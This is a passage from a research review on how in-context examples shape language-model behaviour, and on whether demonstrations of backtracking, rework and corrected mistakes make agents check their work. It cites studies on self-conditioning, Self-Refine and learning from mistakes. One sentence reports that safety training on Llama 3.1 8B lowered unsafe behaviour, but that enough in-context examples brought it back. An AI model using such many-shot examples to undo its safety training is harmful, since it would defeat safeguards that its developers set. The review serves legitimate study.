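Some of what models take from examples is not copying at all. Given the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use this example to argue that the model works out what sort of document it is reading. Documents in the training data have a hidden concept that runs through them, such as "short biography", and a model that infers the concept predicts the text better. At a prompt, the model infers whatever concept the examples share. Its prediction is then a weighted average:

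P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, P(concept | prompt) concentrates on the concept that best explains them. Xie and colleagues proved this for documents produced by hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states. The proof requires each example to carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, which contains jumps, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", that ordinary biographies don't. They also trained small models on artificial documents of this kind. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and learned better when there were more examples or the examples were longer.

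The proof assumes that the model could already have encountered the concept in training. On this account, a demonstration can only select a way of working, not teach a wholly new one. This limit would matter more for the older chat models Tsui studied, whose typical training answers contained no words like "Wait", than for a model trained on many transcripts of people testing and fixing code. The result about length is mildly encouraging, because correction demonstrations are long.

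Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea into a formula for how a model's behaviour changes with the number of examples. It has terms for how likely the model finds each concept at the start (the prior), how well each concept predicts an example, and how efficiently the model uses examples. They fitted it to models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They also compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into a chat assistant. This training lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour came back with enough examples. If training has only made checking unlikely, examples should be able to bring checking back too.

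Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. On the real models, formulas with no basis in Bayesian theory fitted about as well as the Bayesian one. The Bayesian formula extrapolated better in small models trained on artificial data. When fitted to the first 5% of the points on each curve and used to predict the rest, it had an average error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the best alternative.

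The part of this work that comes closest to studying conduct is about personas. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered as a persona, such as a narcissist. They then asked it whether a new statement was something it would say. The answers barely changed with few examples, changed quickly around a tipping point, and then levelled off. The Bayesian model's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities, though the Bayesian model fitted averages better than individual cases. The answers were also only a single "Yes" or "No", which is easier to imitate than keeping up a practice over a hundred steps.

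### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the model's output depends on which of two authors it takes to be writing the transcript, one who checks finished work or one who doesn't. Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence from an author who checks ÷ probability from one who does not)

The prior odds that the author checks their work are 1:9. An author who checks is five times as likely to write a correction demonstration as one who doesn't, so each demonstration multiplies the odds by 5, and three of them raise the odds to 125:9. Once the agent starts work, each turn without a check multiplies the odds by 0.7, because an author who checks is a little less likely to write such a turn.

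| Context so far | Odds that the author checks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 1:9 | 10% |
| One demonstration | 5:9 | 36% |
| Two demonstrations | 25:9 | 74% |
| Three demonstrations | 125:9 | 93% |
| Three demonstrations, 5 turns without a check | 2.33:1 | 70% |
| Three demonstrations, 8 turns without a check | 0.80:1 | 44% |
| Three demonstrations, 10 turns without a check | 0.39:1 | 28% |

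Each unchecked turn is weak evidence, but there are many of them. One demonstration offsets about four and a half unchecked turns (ln 5 ÷ −ln 0.7), so a fourth demonstration would delay the decline but not prevent it.

The agent's record can also support the demonstration. If one author checked on 37% of turns and the other on 10%, their chances of not checking would be 63% and 90%, which gives the ratio of 0.7. A turn with a check would then multiply the odds by 3.7. If two of the ten turns contained checks, the probability would end at 92% instead of 28%. The agent's first few turns therefore matter a good deal, because they either support the demonstration or begin to contradict it.

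The example's assumption that every unchecked turn is evidence of carelessness is doubtful, because a careful programmer also spends many turns reading files and writing code before there is anything to check. Careful and careless authors would behave alike on those turns, so the ratio would be close to 1. The erosion should come mainly from turns when a careful author would have checked and the agent did not, such as when it finished one part of a job and went straight on to the next.

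The example also gives every demonstration equal weight. Bigelow and colleagues found that further examples count for less, and fitted the relation:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the log of the prior odds, γ is the weight of the first example, and α measures how quickly the weight declines. In the illustration, an α of 0.5 would lower the probability after three demonstrations from 93% to 64%, and it would take nine demonstrations to reach 93%. The agent's own turns presumably lose weight in a similar way, so the discount doesn't necessarily favour either the demonstrations or the agent's turns.

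### Imitating a record of errors

The best evidence that models imitate their own earlier output comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Its long task was designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt supplied a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. Worked examples at the top of the prompt showed the model how to do this.

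All but the smallest models had near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. Yet fewer than half of the runs by the best of them, Qwen3-32B without its thinking mode, were free of errors after 15 turns. Even at a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would have only an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99). The models also did worse on individual turns as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right.

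This decline might have come from the longer context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy with an error-free history had to come from length, and any further loss when they increased the number of errors at the same length had to come from the errors.

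Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. Length affected larger models less. Three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers put more errors into it. Sinha and colleagues think larger models may be more prone to self-conditioning, because they are better at producing a likely continuation of whatever context they have.

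The models were responding to how well the earlier turns had been done, and not only to their format, since right and wrong answers were both just a number between two tags. As in the worked example, the history had come to look like the work of somebody who is bad at sums. The correct examples at the top of the prompt did not prevent this.

Read literally, the scoring would count a turn as wrong if the model abandoned a faulty total and restored the true one. This probably explains little of the decline, because models that had to reply with a bare number had little means of restoring the true total after 99 turns.

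Another observation from the same study is closer to correction demonstrations. In some runs, Sinha and colleagues asked the models to think step by step and included written-out reasoning in the examples. When the conversation history kept only the final answers, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after a few turns, even though the instruction and examples were still in the prompt. Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, often did this. When the researchers left the reasoning in the history, the models kept reasoning. The researchers ran into this problem while setting up the experiment and did not measure it carefully. Still, within a few turns the models followed the pattern in the history rather than the one shown at the top of the prompt. A scaffold that deletes an agent's checks from the history to save space could similarly cause the agent to stop checking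 its work.

### Failed runs by agents

Keeping a running total is very different from an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' notes on failed runs from three benchmarks. GAIA asks questions that require searching and using tools, ALFWorld sets household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop has agents buy products from a simulated online shop. They looked for failures in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, misjudged its progress because of its own earlier output, or planned badly because it had blamed the wrong cause. They estimate that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resemble self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and looking through pages of unsuitable products, so it could never finish the task.

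These percentages show how often failed runs contain something similar, not how often self-conditioning caused the failure. An agent may repeat a mistake because it misunderstands the task the same way each time, and would do so even if it couldn't see its earlier attempts. Sinha and colleagues included no successful runs for comparison. They also acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks, which is why they built an artificial one.

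*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison, using programming tasks. It reports that small code models wrote nearly identical programs far more often when they could see their previous attempt than when they started afresh. Having the model first write down why the attempt had failed reduced the near-identical programs by about a third. But with this method, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) solved 6.1 percentage points fewer problems than when it started afresh. A model with 7 billion parameters did equally well with either method, but explaining the failure first took 2.5 times as much output.

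### Attempts to break the pattern

Sinha and colleagues tried to stop self-conditioning by prompting the models at every turn to verify their previous total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before going on. The Gemma 3 models, which also wrote out their reasoning, became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks used so much context that the models ran out of it sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. A demonstration that makes an agent check everything at every step could run into the same problems.

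Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in its context, and a smaller window helped more. This works for a running total, where the model needs only the last total and the next word, but an agent fixing a program may need a file it read fifty turns ago. Deleting a failure can also increase repetition. In Gumaan's experiments, removing the failed call and retrying from the earlier context multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because the model received the same context and produced the same call again.

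Thinking before answering had the largest effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task, may have weakened the models' tendency to continue the pattern in their context. They also removed the models' thoughts from earlier turns, so the models may have approached each turn afresh. They saw no references to earlier answers in the models' thoughts. Written reasoning did not help without this training. Gemma 3 models were still influenced by earlier errors when given a history of artificial reasoning.

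Most current agents use models trained to reason, so the effect in the running-total task may be smaller for them than it was for the models without thinking, but it has not disappeared. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes reasoning models that get stuck repeating themselves in their own thoughts, and lists self-conditioning among the things that can make this worse. An agent also can't ignore its record as easily as a model that is adding up numbers, because it has to look back at its earlier work to find files and test results.

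Reminders are another possibility. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process and number a long series of records. Partway through, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a line stating the last correct number came before every later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. Continuing from the wrong number is simpler than self-conditioning, because the model was only carrying a value forward, as the task had told it to.

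Serval then made the task harder by putting irrelevant text before each message, which caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. The model made no counting errors when Serval repeated the reminder every time. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. In those 15 runs, the model recovered and stayed correct in four, recovered but later failed in four, recovered only briefly in one, and never recovered in five. The remaining run ended too soon to tell. Longer reminders could do harm. When Serval repeated the full rules of the task before every record, the model began to misidentify duplicate records within 25 steps in all eight runs, an error it never made that early without the rules.

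### How long can an example at the top compete?

None of these studies put a correction demonstration at the top of an agent's prompt and counted how many turns its effect lasted. The steady decline in the worked example is a guess about both shape and speed, and studies of long conversations disagree about both. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models unrelated questions at different points in real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps. A model that declined to name a favourite programming language in a fresh chat might choose Python after part of a session. The manner of answering shifted noticeably in 17 of 23 models. Most of the shift was present at the earliest point measured, and it did not build up afterwards. By contrast, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 faced 2 to 10 rounds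 of one-sided persuasion, their stated opinions changed early but their behaviour changed more as the conversation went on.

Checking is behaviour, so the second pattern may be the better guide, though persuasion is very different from neglecting to run tests. For models that do not think before answering, the lost reasoning in Sinha and colleagues' experiment suggests that an example stops working within a few turns once the record contradicts it. The effect probably lasts longer in reasoning models, but their context still influences them. Ding and colleagues found that reasoning models shifted in manner about as often as others.

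If an agent already checks its work, the record of its earlier steps would support that habit whether or not the prompt contained an example. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied, for instance, checked nearly every candidate. But anything the demonstration added to the habit, such as testing an impossible date, might fade, because an agent that has run a dozen easy tests has a dozen examples of easy testing in its context, all more recent than the one in the prompt.

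Repeating part of the lesson late in the task might help. Just before their questions, Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and gave one example of a correctly formatted answer. This restored the original manner in nearly all the models, and the effect did not noticeably fade over the stretches they tested. The content may not have mattered much, because on other formatting tasks an unrelated exchange with the same structure worked equally well. The measurements of manner are also shaky, because the scores came from other language models acting as judges, and in a larger comparison five judges disagreed about whether the average model had drifted at all.

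Together with Serval's results, this favours a short, specific reminder over a second copy of the whole demonstration. The agent needs the reminder most when it has a candidate solution and is about to stop, which may be a hundred turns after it read the prompt. A scaffold could then insert a line such as "Before finishing, run the program on an input it should reject."

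## Do examples of backtracking and rework change how a model solves problems?

Examples of backtracking and rework can greatly change how a model solves problems, at least on puzzles. The most direct experiments use games such as the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Most first attempts fail, so the player has to backtrack, which means giving up on one combination and going back to try another. This is much like the rework in a correction demonstration, except that a dead end is not really an error, because the arithmetic is correct but doesn't lead to 24.

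### Writing the search into the prompt

Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm of Thoughts*, gave GPT-4 demonstrations that kept the dead ends in. The researchers wrote down how they had solved some games themselves, picked from these records at random and put them into a uniform layout. One demonstration uses the numbers 9, 5, 5 and 5. Condensed and lightly reworded, it goes like this:

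```
FIRST TRY    9 - 5 = 4, which leaves 5, 5, 4
   5 + 5 = 10, leaving 10 and 4:  makes 14, 6 or 40, not 24
   5 - 5 = 0,  leaving 4 and 0:   makes 4 or 0, not 24
   (six more combinations, none of which makes 24)

SECOND TRY   5 + 5 = 10, which leaves 10, 9, 5
   10 + 9 = 19, leaving 19 and 5: 19 + 5 = 24, found

ANSWER       ((5 + 5) + 9) + 5 = 24
```

The usual alternative, a chain-of-thought demonstration, would show only the three steps that worked. The researchers compared the two, along with some other methods, on 100 fairly hard games.

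| Method | Games solved | Calls to the model per game | Tokens written per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with answers only | 7.3% | 1 | 18 |
| Chain-of-thought demonstrations | 4.0% | 1 | 46 |
| Chain-of-thought, vote among 100 attempts | 9.0% | 100 | 4,620 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 69% | 109 | 5,500 |
| Demonstrations of a search | 71% | 1 | 998 |

In Tree of Thoughts, a separate program runs the search and repeatedly calls the model to propose and judge moves. With the new demonstrations, GPT-4 did about as well by writing out the whole search in a single call.

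The model clearly adopted the demonstrated way of working, but it is harder to say what in the demonstrations was responsible for the gain. GPT-4 wrote about twenty times as much per game as it did with chain-of-thought, and some of the gain may come from the extra length. The 100-attempt vote doesn't settle this, because a correct answer that appears in only a few attempts can easily lose. The search prompt also included instructions for testing the last two numbers and a statement that every game had a solution. The chain-of-thought prompt was probably too short to include the same advice.

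A comparison within the study gives better evidence of copying. Sel and colleagues made one version of the prompt whose examples each reached a solution within one or two first moves, and another whose examples each tried three to five additional first moves. GPT-4's searches became shorter with the short examples and longer with the long ones. It solved only 48% of the games with the short examples, and with the long ones it solved somewhat fewer than with the original prompt. The examples apparently set how long the model kept looking. If this carries over to agents, a demonstration in which the first test exposes the bug could teach an agent to run one test and stop.

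GPT-4 didn't follow the examples mechanically, though. It examined fewer combinations than the ordinary kind of search program the examples imitated, apparently because it was better at guessing which first moves were promising.

In three of the failed games, GPT-4 found a solution but kept searching. In four others, it had the right steps but wrote the final expression incorrectly. Checking the finished answer would have caught those four errors, but the demonstrations end once the answer is written out and never show such a check. Learning to abandon a bad route evidently didn't teach GPT-4 to check its completed work.

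The prompt also worked only with a capable model. Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two other capable models of the time, each solved 6% of problems with answer-only demonstrations, and 68% and 55% respectively with search demonstrations. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 3% with either chain-of-thought or search demonstrations. It solved 63% after the researchers fine-tuned it on 900 examples of search, compared with 12% after fine-tuning on chain-of-thought, so it could learn to search, but not from a prompt. This fits the idea that a demonstration selects a way of working the model already has. Stronger models do seem to have had this one already. Silver and colleagues found that even models not advertised as trained to correct themselves would sometimes write "Wait a minute, let me double-check that" after an inserted error.

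### Random wrong turns

Sel and colleagues worried that simply adding failed attempts to the examples would teach a model to keep retrying instead of solving the problem, so they used searches guided by human intuition about which moves looked promising. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) tested whether that intuition was necessary.

Each random example combines steps from one successful attempt at a problem and four failed ones. It begins with a random number of steps from an attempt, jumps to a state in one of the failed attempts, follows that attempt for a random number of steps, and jumps again. It always finishes with the last steps of the successful attempt, so it reads like someone wandering around the problem and then solving it.

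The random examples worked about as well as the human ones. The model solved 70% of the games of 24 with random examples and 71% with human ones. On small crosswords, it filled in 54% of the words with random examples and 52% with human ones. With chain-of-thought and voting, it solved 9.0% of the games and filled in 15.6% of the words. The researchers expected random examples to produce longer, more error-prone solutions, and concluded that the structure of the process matters more than the particular hints.

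This suggests that people writing correction demonstrations needn't choose the wrong turns carefully. But only the choice and order of the wrong turns were random. Every example still ended in a correct solution to its own problem, and the researchers didn't try examples that ended in failure. The earlier crossword prompt left two of its five puzzles unfinished and still worked, so it may not be essential for every example to end in success. The researchers also didn't test examples of equal length with the wrong turns removed, so the results don't show that the wrong turns are what helps.

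### Losing track of the blocks

Demonstrations of search helped much less on planning problems. These involved either rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time (Blocksworld) or moving packages between cities by truck and aeroplane (logistics). GPT-4 solved 35% of the Blocksworld problems with chain-of-thought demonstrations and 45% with demonstrations of search.

The model lost track of where the blocks were. After undoing some moves, it would pick up a block that was under another one in the arrangement it had gone back to. Sel, Jia and Jin therefore wrote the current arrangement into the examples at regular intervals ("A on table, D on table, C on B on table") and numbered the steps so the model could return to a particular one. They tested these changes separately from the random traces.

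| What the demonstrations show | GPT-4, Blocksworld | GPT-4, logistics | Llama 3.1 70B, Blocksworld | Llama 3.1 70B, logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful steps only | 35% | 14% | 6% | 7% |
| Human-guided search | 45% | 24% | 17% | 13% |
| Random search | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |
| Human-guided search, arrangement restated | 84% | 80% | 52% | 73% |
| Random search, arrangement restated | 82% | 80% | 52% | 71% |

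Restating the arrangement accounts for most of the improvement. With it, GPT-4 exceeded the human score of 78% on Blocksworld and matched or beat a system in which an outside program checks each plan and reports the errors. That system scored 82% and 70% with GPT-4. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, solved about 5% of the Blocksworld problems whatever the examples contained.

The Blocksworld prompt printed in the paper supports the same conclusion. Only two of its six demonstrations contain a dead end, and each abandons it within two moves. The other four work steadily towards the goal while keeping a record of the blocks. Examples of backtracking therefore probably don't explain the jump from 45% to over 80%.

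To see how the errors built up, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 70B's estimate of the arrangement it had reached in logistics problems with the one its moves would have produced. They sampled 20 states at each depth, up to a depth of 20 actions. The model was wrong far more often when it did not restate the current arrangement. Serval's reminders of the last correct number probably helped for the same reason. Agents have an advantage because they can look at the real state instead of remembering it. A demonstration for a coding agent could show it undoing an edit, then listing the changed files before trying something else.

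### Demonstrations of feedback and revision

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) studied demonstrations that include criticism of a finished draft, which a search for 24 does not involve. Its scaffold calls the same model to write a draft, then to give feedback on it, and then to revise it. The feedback prompt contains examples of drafts with comments, and the revision prompt adds examples of the improved versions. The feedback and revision calls repeat up to four times.

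The researchers wanted feedback that named a specific fault and proposed a specific change. In one of their examples, the draft adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better, and the revision uses the formula.

GPT-4 gained on nearly everything except mathematics:

| Task | Score for | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
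| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Using up to 30 required concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

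Most of these tasks have no single right answer, and a draft can nearly always be improved. In mathematics, the model first has to notice that something is wrong. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. The examples showed the model what feedback looks like but didn't enable it to find the errors.

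Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases from mathematics and code optimisation in which revision hadn't helped. The feedback mislocated the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In only 6% did the model misapply a good suggestion. They blame poor feedback for nearly all the failures, which is fair on their definitions. In this report, however, repair includes deciding how to fix an error, so by that definition repair failed about twice as often as detection.

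Specific feedback worked better than generic feedback. ChatGPT scored 43.2 on reversing sentiment with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The differences were small on making code faster, where the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, often couldn't write feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied correct feedback, Vicuna-13B tended to repeat its draft or make up a conversation.

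These results don't show whether examples make a model start checking its work, because the scaffold requested feedback every time. Some of the gains are also doubtful, since Huang and colleagues traced ChatGPT's improvement on the required-concepts task to a clearer prompt. All the prompts used demonstrations, so the study can't separate their effect from the effect of asking for feedback.

Sel, Jia and Jin tried the same method on Blocksworld, with up to ten rounds of feedback. GPT-4's score rose only from 35% to 39%. However, one of the four feedback examples they print rejects a valid plan because of a move the plan doesn't contain. If they ran the prompt as printed, it demonstrated a false alarm, which makes the small gain weak evidence against the method. The error is also a good reason to run every check in a demonstration before using it.

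### When the examples enter through training

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) trained the model on examples instead of putting them in the prompt. The study is still relevant here because its controls separate the effect of the checking habit from the effects of text length and answer correctness, which the prompt experiments did not do.

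The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small models on Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a target number that varies. Both models started with low accuracy, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to verify its results and backtrack, while Llama did not.

They then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or beat Qwen. Two control groups, fine-tuned on empty reasoning or on placeholder text as long as the real solutions, stayed at 30% to 35%, so the extra length alone did not help. Solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

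A model that reads a flawed demonstration in its prompt starts the task without the reinforcement learning that Llama received after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gave Llama a habit, and thousands of rewarded attempts then taught it to use the habit well. Gandhi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened less useful habits. It could also correct any bad arithmetic Llama had learned from the wrong solutions.

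Too much backtracking in the examples can hurt performance even when they are used for training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, fine-tuned small models on solutions that backtracked from dead ends a fixed number of times, then applied reinforcement learning. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B scored 38.9% after examples with no backtracks, 69.7% with one, 60.8% with two and 32.4% with three. One backtrack was also best for a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B. On an easier puzzle about transforming a row of cells, all three models tested did best with none. On Sudoku they did best with five or ten, although the results were erratic.

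Models can also copy the inefficiencies in the searches they are trained on. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny model on a simple program's searches for solutions to Countdown puzzles, including its wrong turns. The model tended to make more mistakes on the puzzles where the program had made more. With equal computing power, a model trained only on correct solutions and allowed several independent attempts did better on Countdown, but the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

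### Does form matter more than content?

Examples with random wrong turns work as well as examples with sensible ones, and wrong solutions can train a model as well as right ones. But the evidence doesn't show that an example only has to look like checking to be effective.

Cai and colleagues tested the idea by shuffling their best training examples so that each question came with the solution to a different one. The solutions kept their tidy layout and backtracking, but reinforcement learning then produced almost no improvement. Examples with wrong answers to the right question had still been useful, so the reasoning apparently has to be about the question it accompanies, even if it is wrong. The planning results are also evidence that form alone isn't enough, since the model did far better when the examples kept an explicit record of the blocks. Specific feedback in Self-Refine also helped,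 though by less.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the choice of wrong turns in an example matters little as long as the example is about its own problem and clearly shows where the work stands after each wrong turn. The number of wrong turns probably matters too, because GPT-4 copied the length of the searches in its examples. The training results can't show whether a prompt can safely include wrong final answers.

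These results all come from tasks where answers are easy to check. It's easy to see that 19 + 5 is 24 and that 10 + 4 isn't, so a model that keeps trying will recognise the answer when it reaches it. For Luo and colleagues' terminal agents, a passed check was much weaker evidence that the work was correct. Most of the studies also report only final scores, which don't show how many errors the model caught. A rise from 4% to 71% could come from better first moves, more attempts or better recognition of failure.

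The prompt experiments also used models that are now two or more generations old. Newer reasoning models already search at length without examples, so they have less to gain from them. Puzzles also let a model start over freely. It writes "second try" and all four numbers are available again, whereas an agent that has emailed a customer the wrong booking can't unsend the email.

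## Should the examples contain mistakes, and whose?

The draft in the `parse_date` demonstration contains a deliberate mistake. A prompt could instead leave mistakes out or use ones the agent itself has made. Experiments on mathematics suggest that wrong answers in a prompt usually help somewhat, although explaining them may not help. The source of the mistakes has mattered in model training, but there is very little evidence about whether it matters in prompts.

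### Wrong answers beside right ones

In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models prompts containing eight worked mathematics problems. One version showed only a correct solution to each problem. Another showed a wrong solution and then the correct one. The third version put an explanation of the mistake between the two solutions, so it most resembles a demonstration of correction.

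In one problem, the task is to find the calories in a box of four bags, each holding 20 cookies of 20 calories. The wrong solution calculates 400 calories per bag, then divides by four. According to the explanation, it should have multiplied by the number of bags, and the right solution gets 1,600. Older and weaker models wrote the wrong solutions, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations.

After the examples, each model did one of four tasks. It labelled a solution as right or wrong, labelled a single step, edited a solution that it knew to be wrong, or solved a new problem. The problems came from four datasets, from grade-school arithmetic to competition mathematics, although only the competition set had labels for single steps. Averaging the published results over models and datasets gives:

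| Task | Right solutions only | Wrong solutions, explained | Wrong solutions, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a solution (F1 score) | 59.0 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| Labelling a single step (F1 score) | 45.8 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| Editing a wrong solution (% right) | 35.3 | 37.5 | 39.7 |
| Solving a new problem (% right) | 55.1 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

Prompts that included unexplained mistakes did best on every task. They beat prompts with only correct solutions in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and prompts with explained mistakes in 88%. The extra text probably isn't the reason. When Alazraki and colleagues increased the number of examples in the correct-only prompt from eight to fourteen, to make it about as long as the prompt with mistakes, the prompt with mistakes still did better in over 80% of cases.

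### Better at fixing, less reliably better at finding

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. With only right solutions as examples, Llama 3 70B solved 91.8% of new GSM8K problems, compared with 92.8% with explained mistakes and 93.3% with unexplained ones. Its editing score rose from 81.3% to 84.2% and 84.8%, respectively. But on AQuA, a set of algebra problems from postgraduate admissions tests, its score for labelling solutions as right or wrong fell from 66.6 to 55.7 with explained mistakes and 56.6 with unexplained ones. On the competition problems, that score fell from 31.7 to about 19. A developer who counted only solved problems would have seen an improvement and missed that the model had become worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

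Most of the other models did not show this drop. Across the seven models and four datasets, adding unexplained mistakes to the examples raised the labelling score in 24 of 28 comparisons with examples containing only right solutions. Explained mistakes raised it in only 10 of 28, but raised the editing score in 17. Labelling a solution tests detection, while editing one mostly tests repair, because the model is already told that something is wrong. Explained mistakes, the kind that a correction demonstration contains, therefore helped with repair more often than with detection.

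Some of the gains in labelling may come from a greater readiness to call solutions wrong rather than from better detection. The F1 score combines how often a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and here each label counts in proportion to how common it is. If nine solutions in ten are wrong, a model that calls everything wrong would score about 85, and one that calls everything right would score about 2. On the competition problems, Command R+ went from 16.1 to 59.5 after seeing unexplained mistakes. The solutions came from two small models, so most were presumably wrong, and Command R+ may have improved its score just by calling more of them wrong. In an agent, that tendency would also produce false alarms.

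The models were also judging work that other models had written. Tsui found that models correct an error much more readily when it appears to be someone else's, so these scores may overstate how well the same prompts would help a model check its own work.

### Is the explanation worth including?

In the `parse_date` demonstration, the ERROR FOUND part explains the mistake. The results above suggest that a model could often infer this explanation from the draft and the rework. Alazraki and colleagues checked this by having people rate 300 of the reasons that models gave for their labels, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.68 when the prompt contained only correct solutions, 1.01 when it included explained mistakes and 0.98 when it included unexplained ones. In one case, the solution to be labelled used x for the number of fish but never solved for x. A model that had seen only correct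 solutions labelled it correct and made up an answer of 14. With either kind of mistake in the prompt, the model identified the solution as unfinished.

The researchers think explanations may hurt by constraining the model unnecessarily. An explanation describes what went wrong in one solution, and a model might then look for the same mistake in the next.

But other results suggest the opposite. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) tested two models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, word puzzles, law and news.

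| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 61.2% | 64.2% |
| Wrong and right answers, unexplained | 57.0% | 59.6% |
| Wrong and right answers, explained | 60.3% | 61.1% |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, mistakes lowered accuracy, and explaining them recovered some of the loss. The disagreement with Alazraki's results may come from how the wrong answers were produced. Li and colleagues were reproducing an earlier method, contrastive chain-of-thought, which originally makes a wrong answer by shuffling the numbers and equations in a right one. If they kept that step, the wrong answers were nonsense, and a model can't learn much by comparing nonsense with a right answer. Alazraki's examples used mistakes that a model had really made.

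On this evidence the explanation is optional, at least in mathematics. Neither study shows whether the test result in the demonstration is also optional, because neither gave its models any outside evidence, such as the output of `parse_date("31/02/2024")`. An author who wants a shorter demonstration should cut the explanation before the test.

### Turning mistakes into rules

A prompt can also use mistakes without showing them. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called LEAP, which starts from the few solved examples that a prompt would contain anyway. The model attempts each example 15 times, with enough randomness that some attempts go wrong. It then compares each wrong attempt with the right answer and writes a lesson, and in one version it condenses the lessons into about five rules. The final prompt contains the original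 correct examples and the lessons or rules. One rule, for a reading test that involves numbers, is to calculate at full precision and round only at the end.

GPT-4 gained most on that reading test, DROP, rising from 72.1% to 79.6%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it rose from 36.4% to 39.7%. The gains in mathematics were about one point or less. Other models gained less, and some scored lower than before. Gemini Pro fell from 28.3% to 23.7% on HotpotQA with the full list of lessons, apparently because the lessons were wordy and too closely tied to the examples they came from. Early trials with open-source models showed no improvement. Those models wrote sensible rules but didn't follow them, which is a reason not to rely on a line such as "always test an impossible date".

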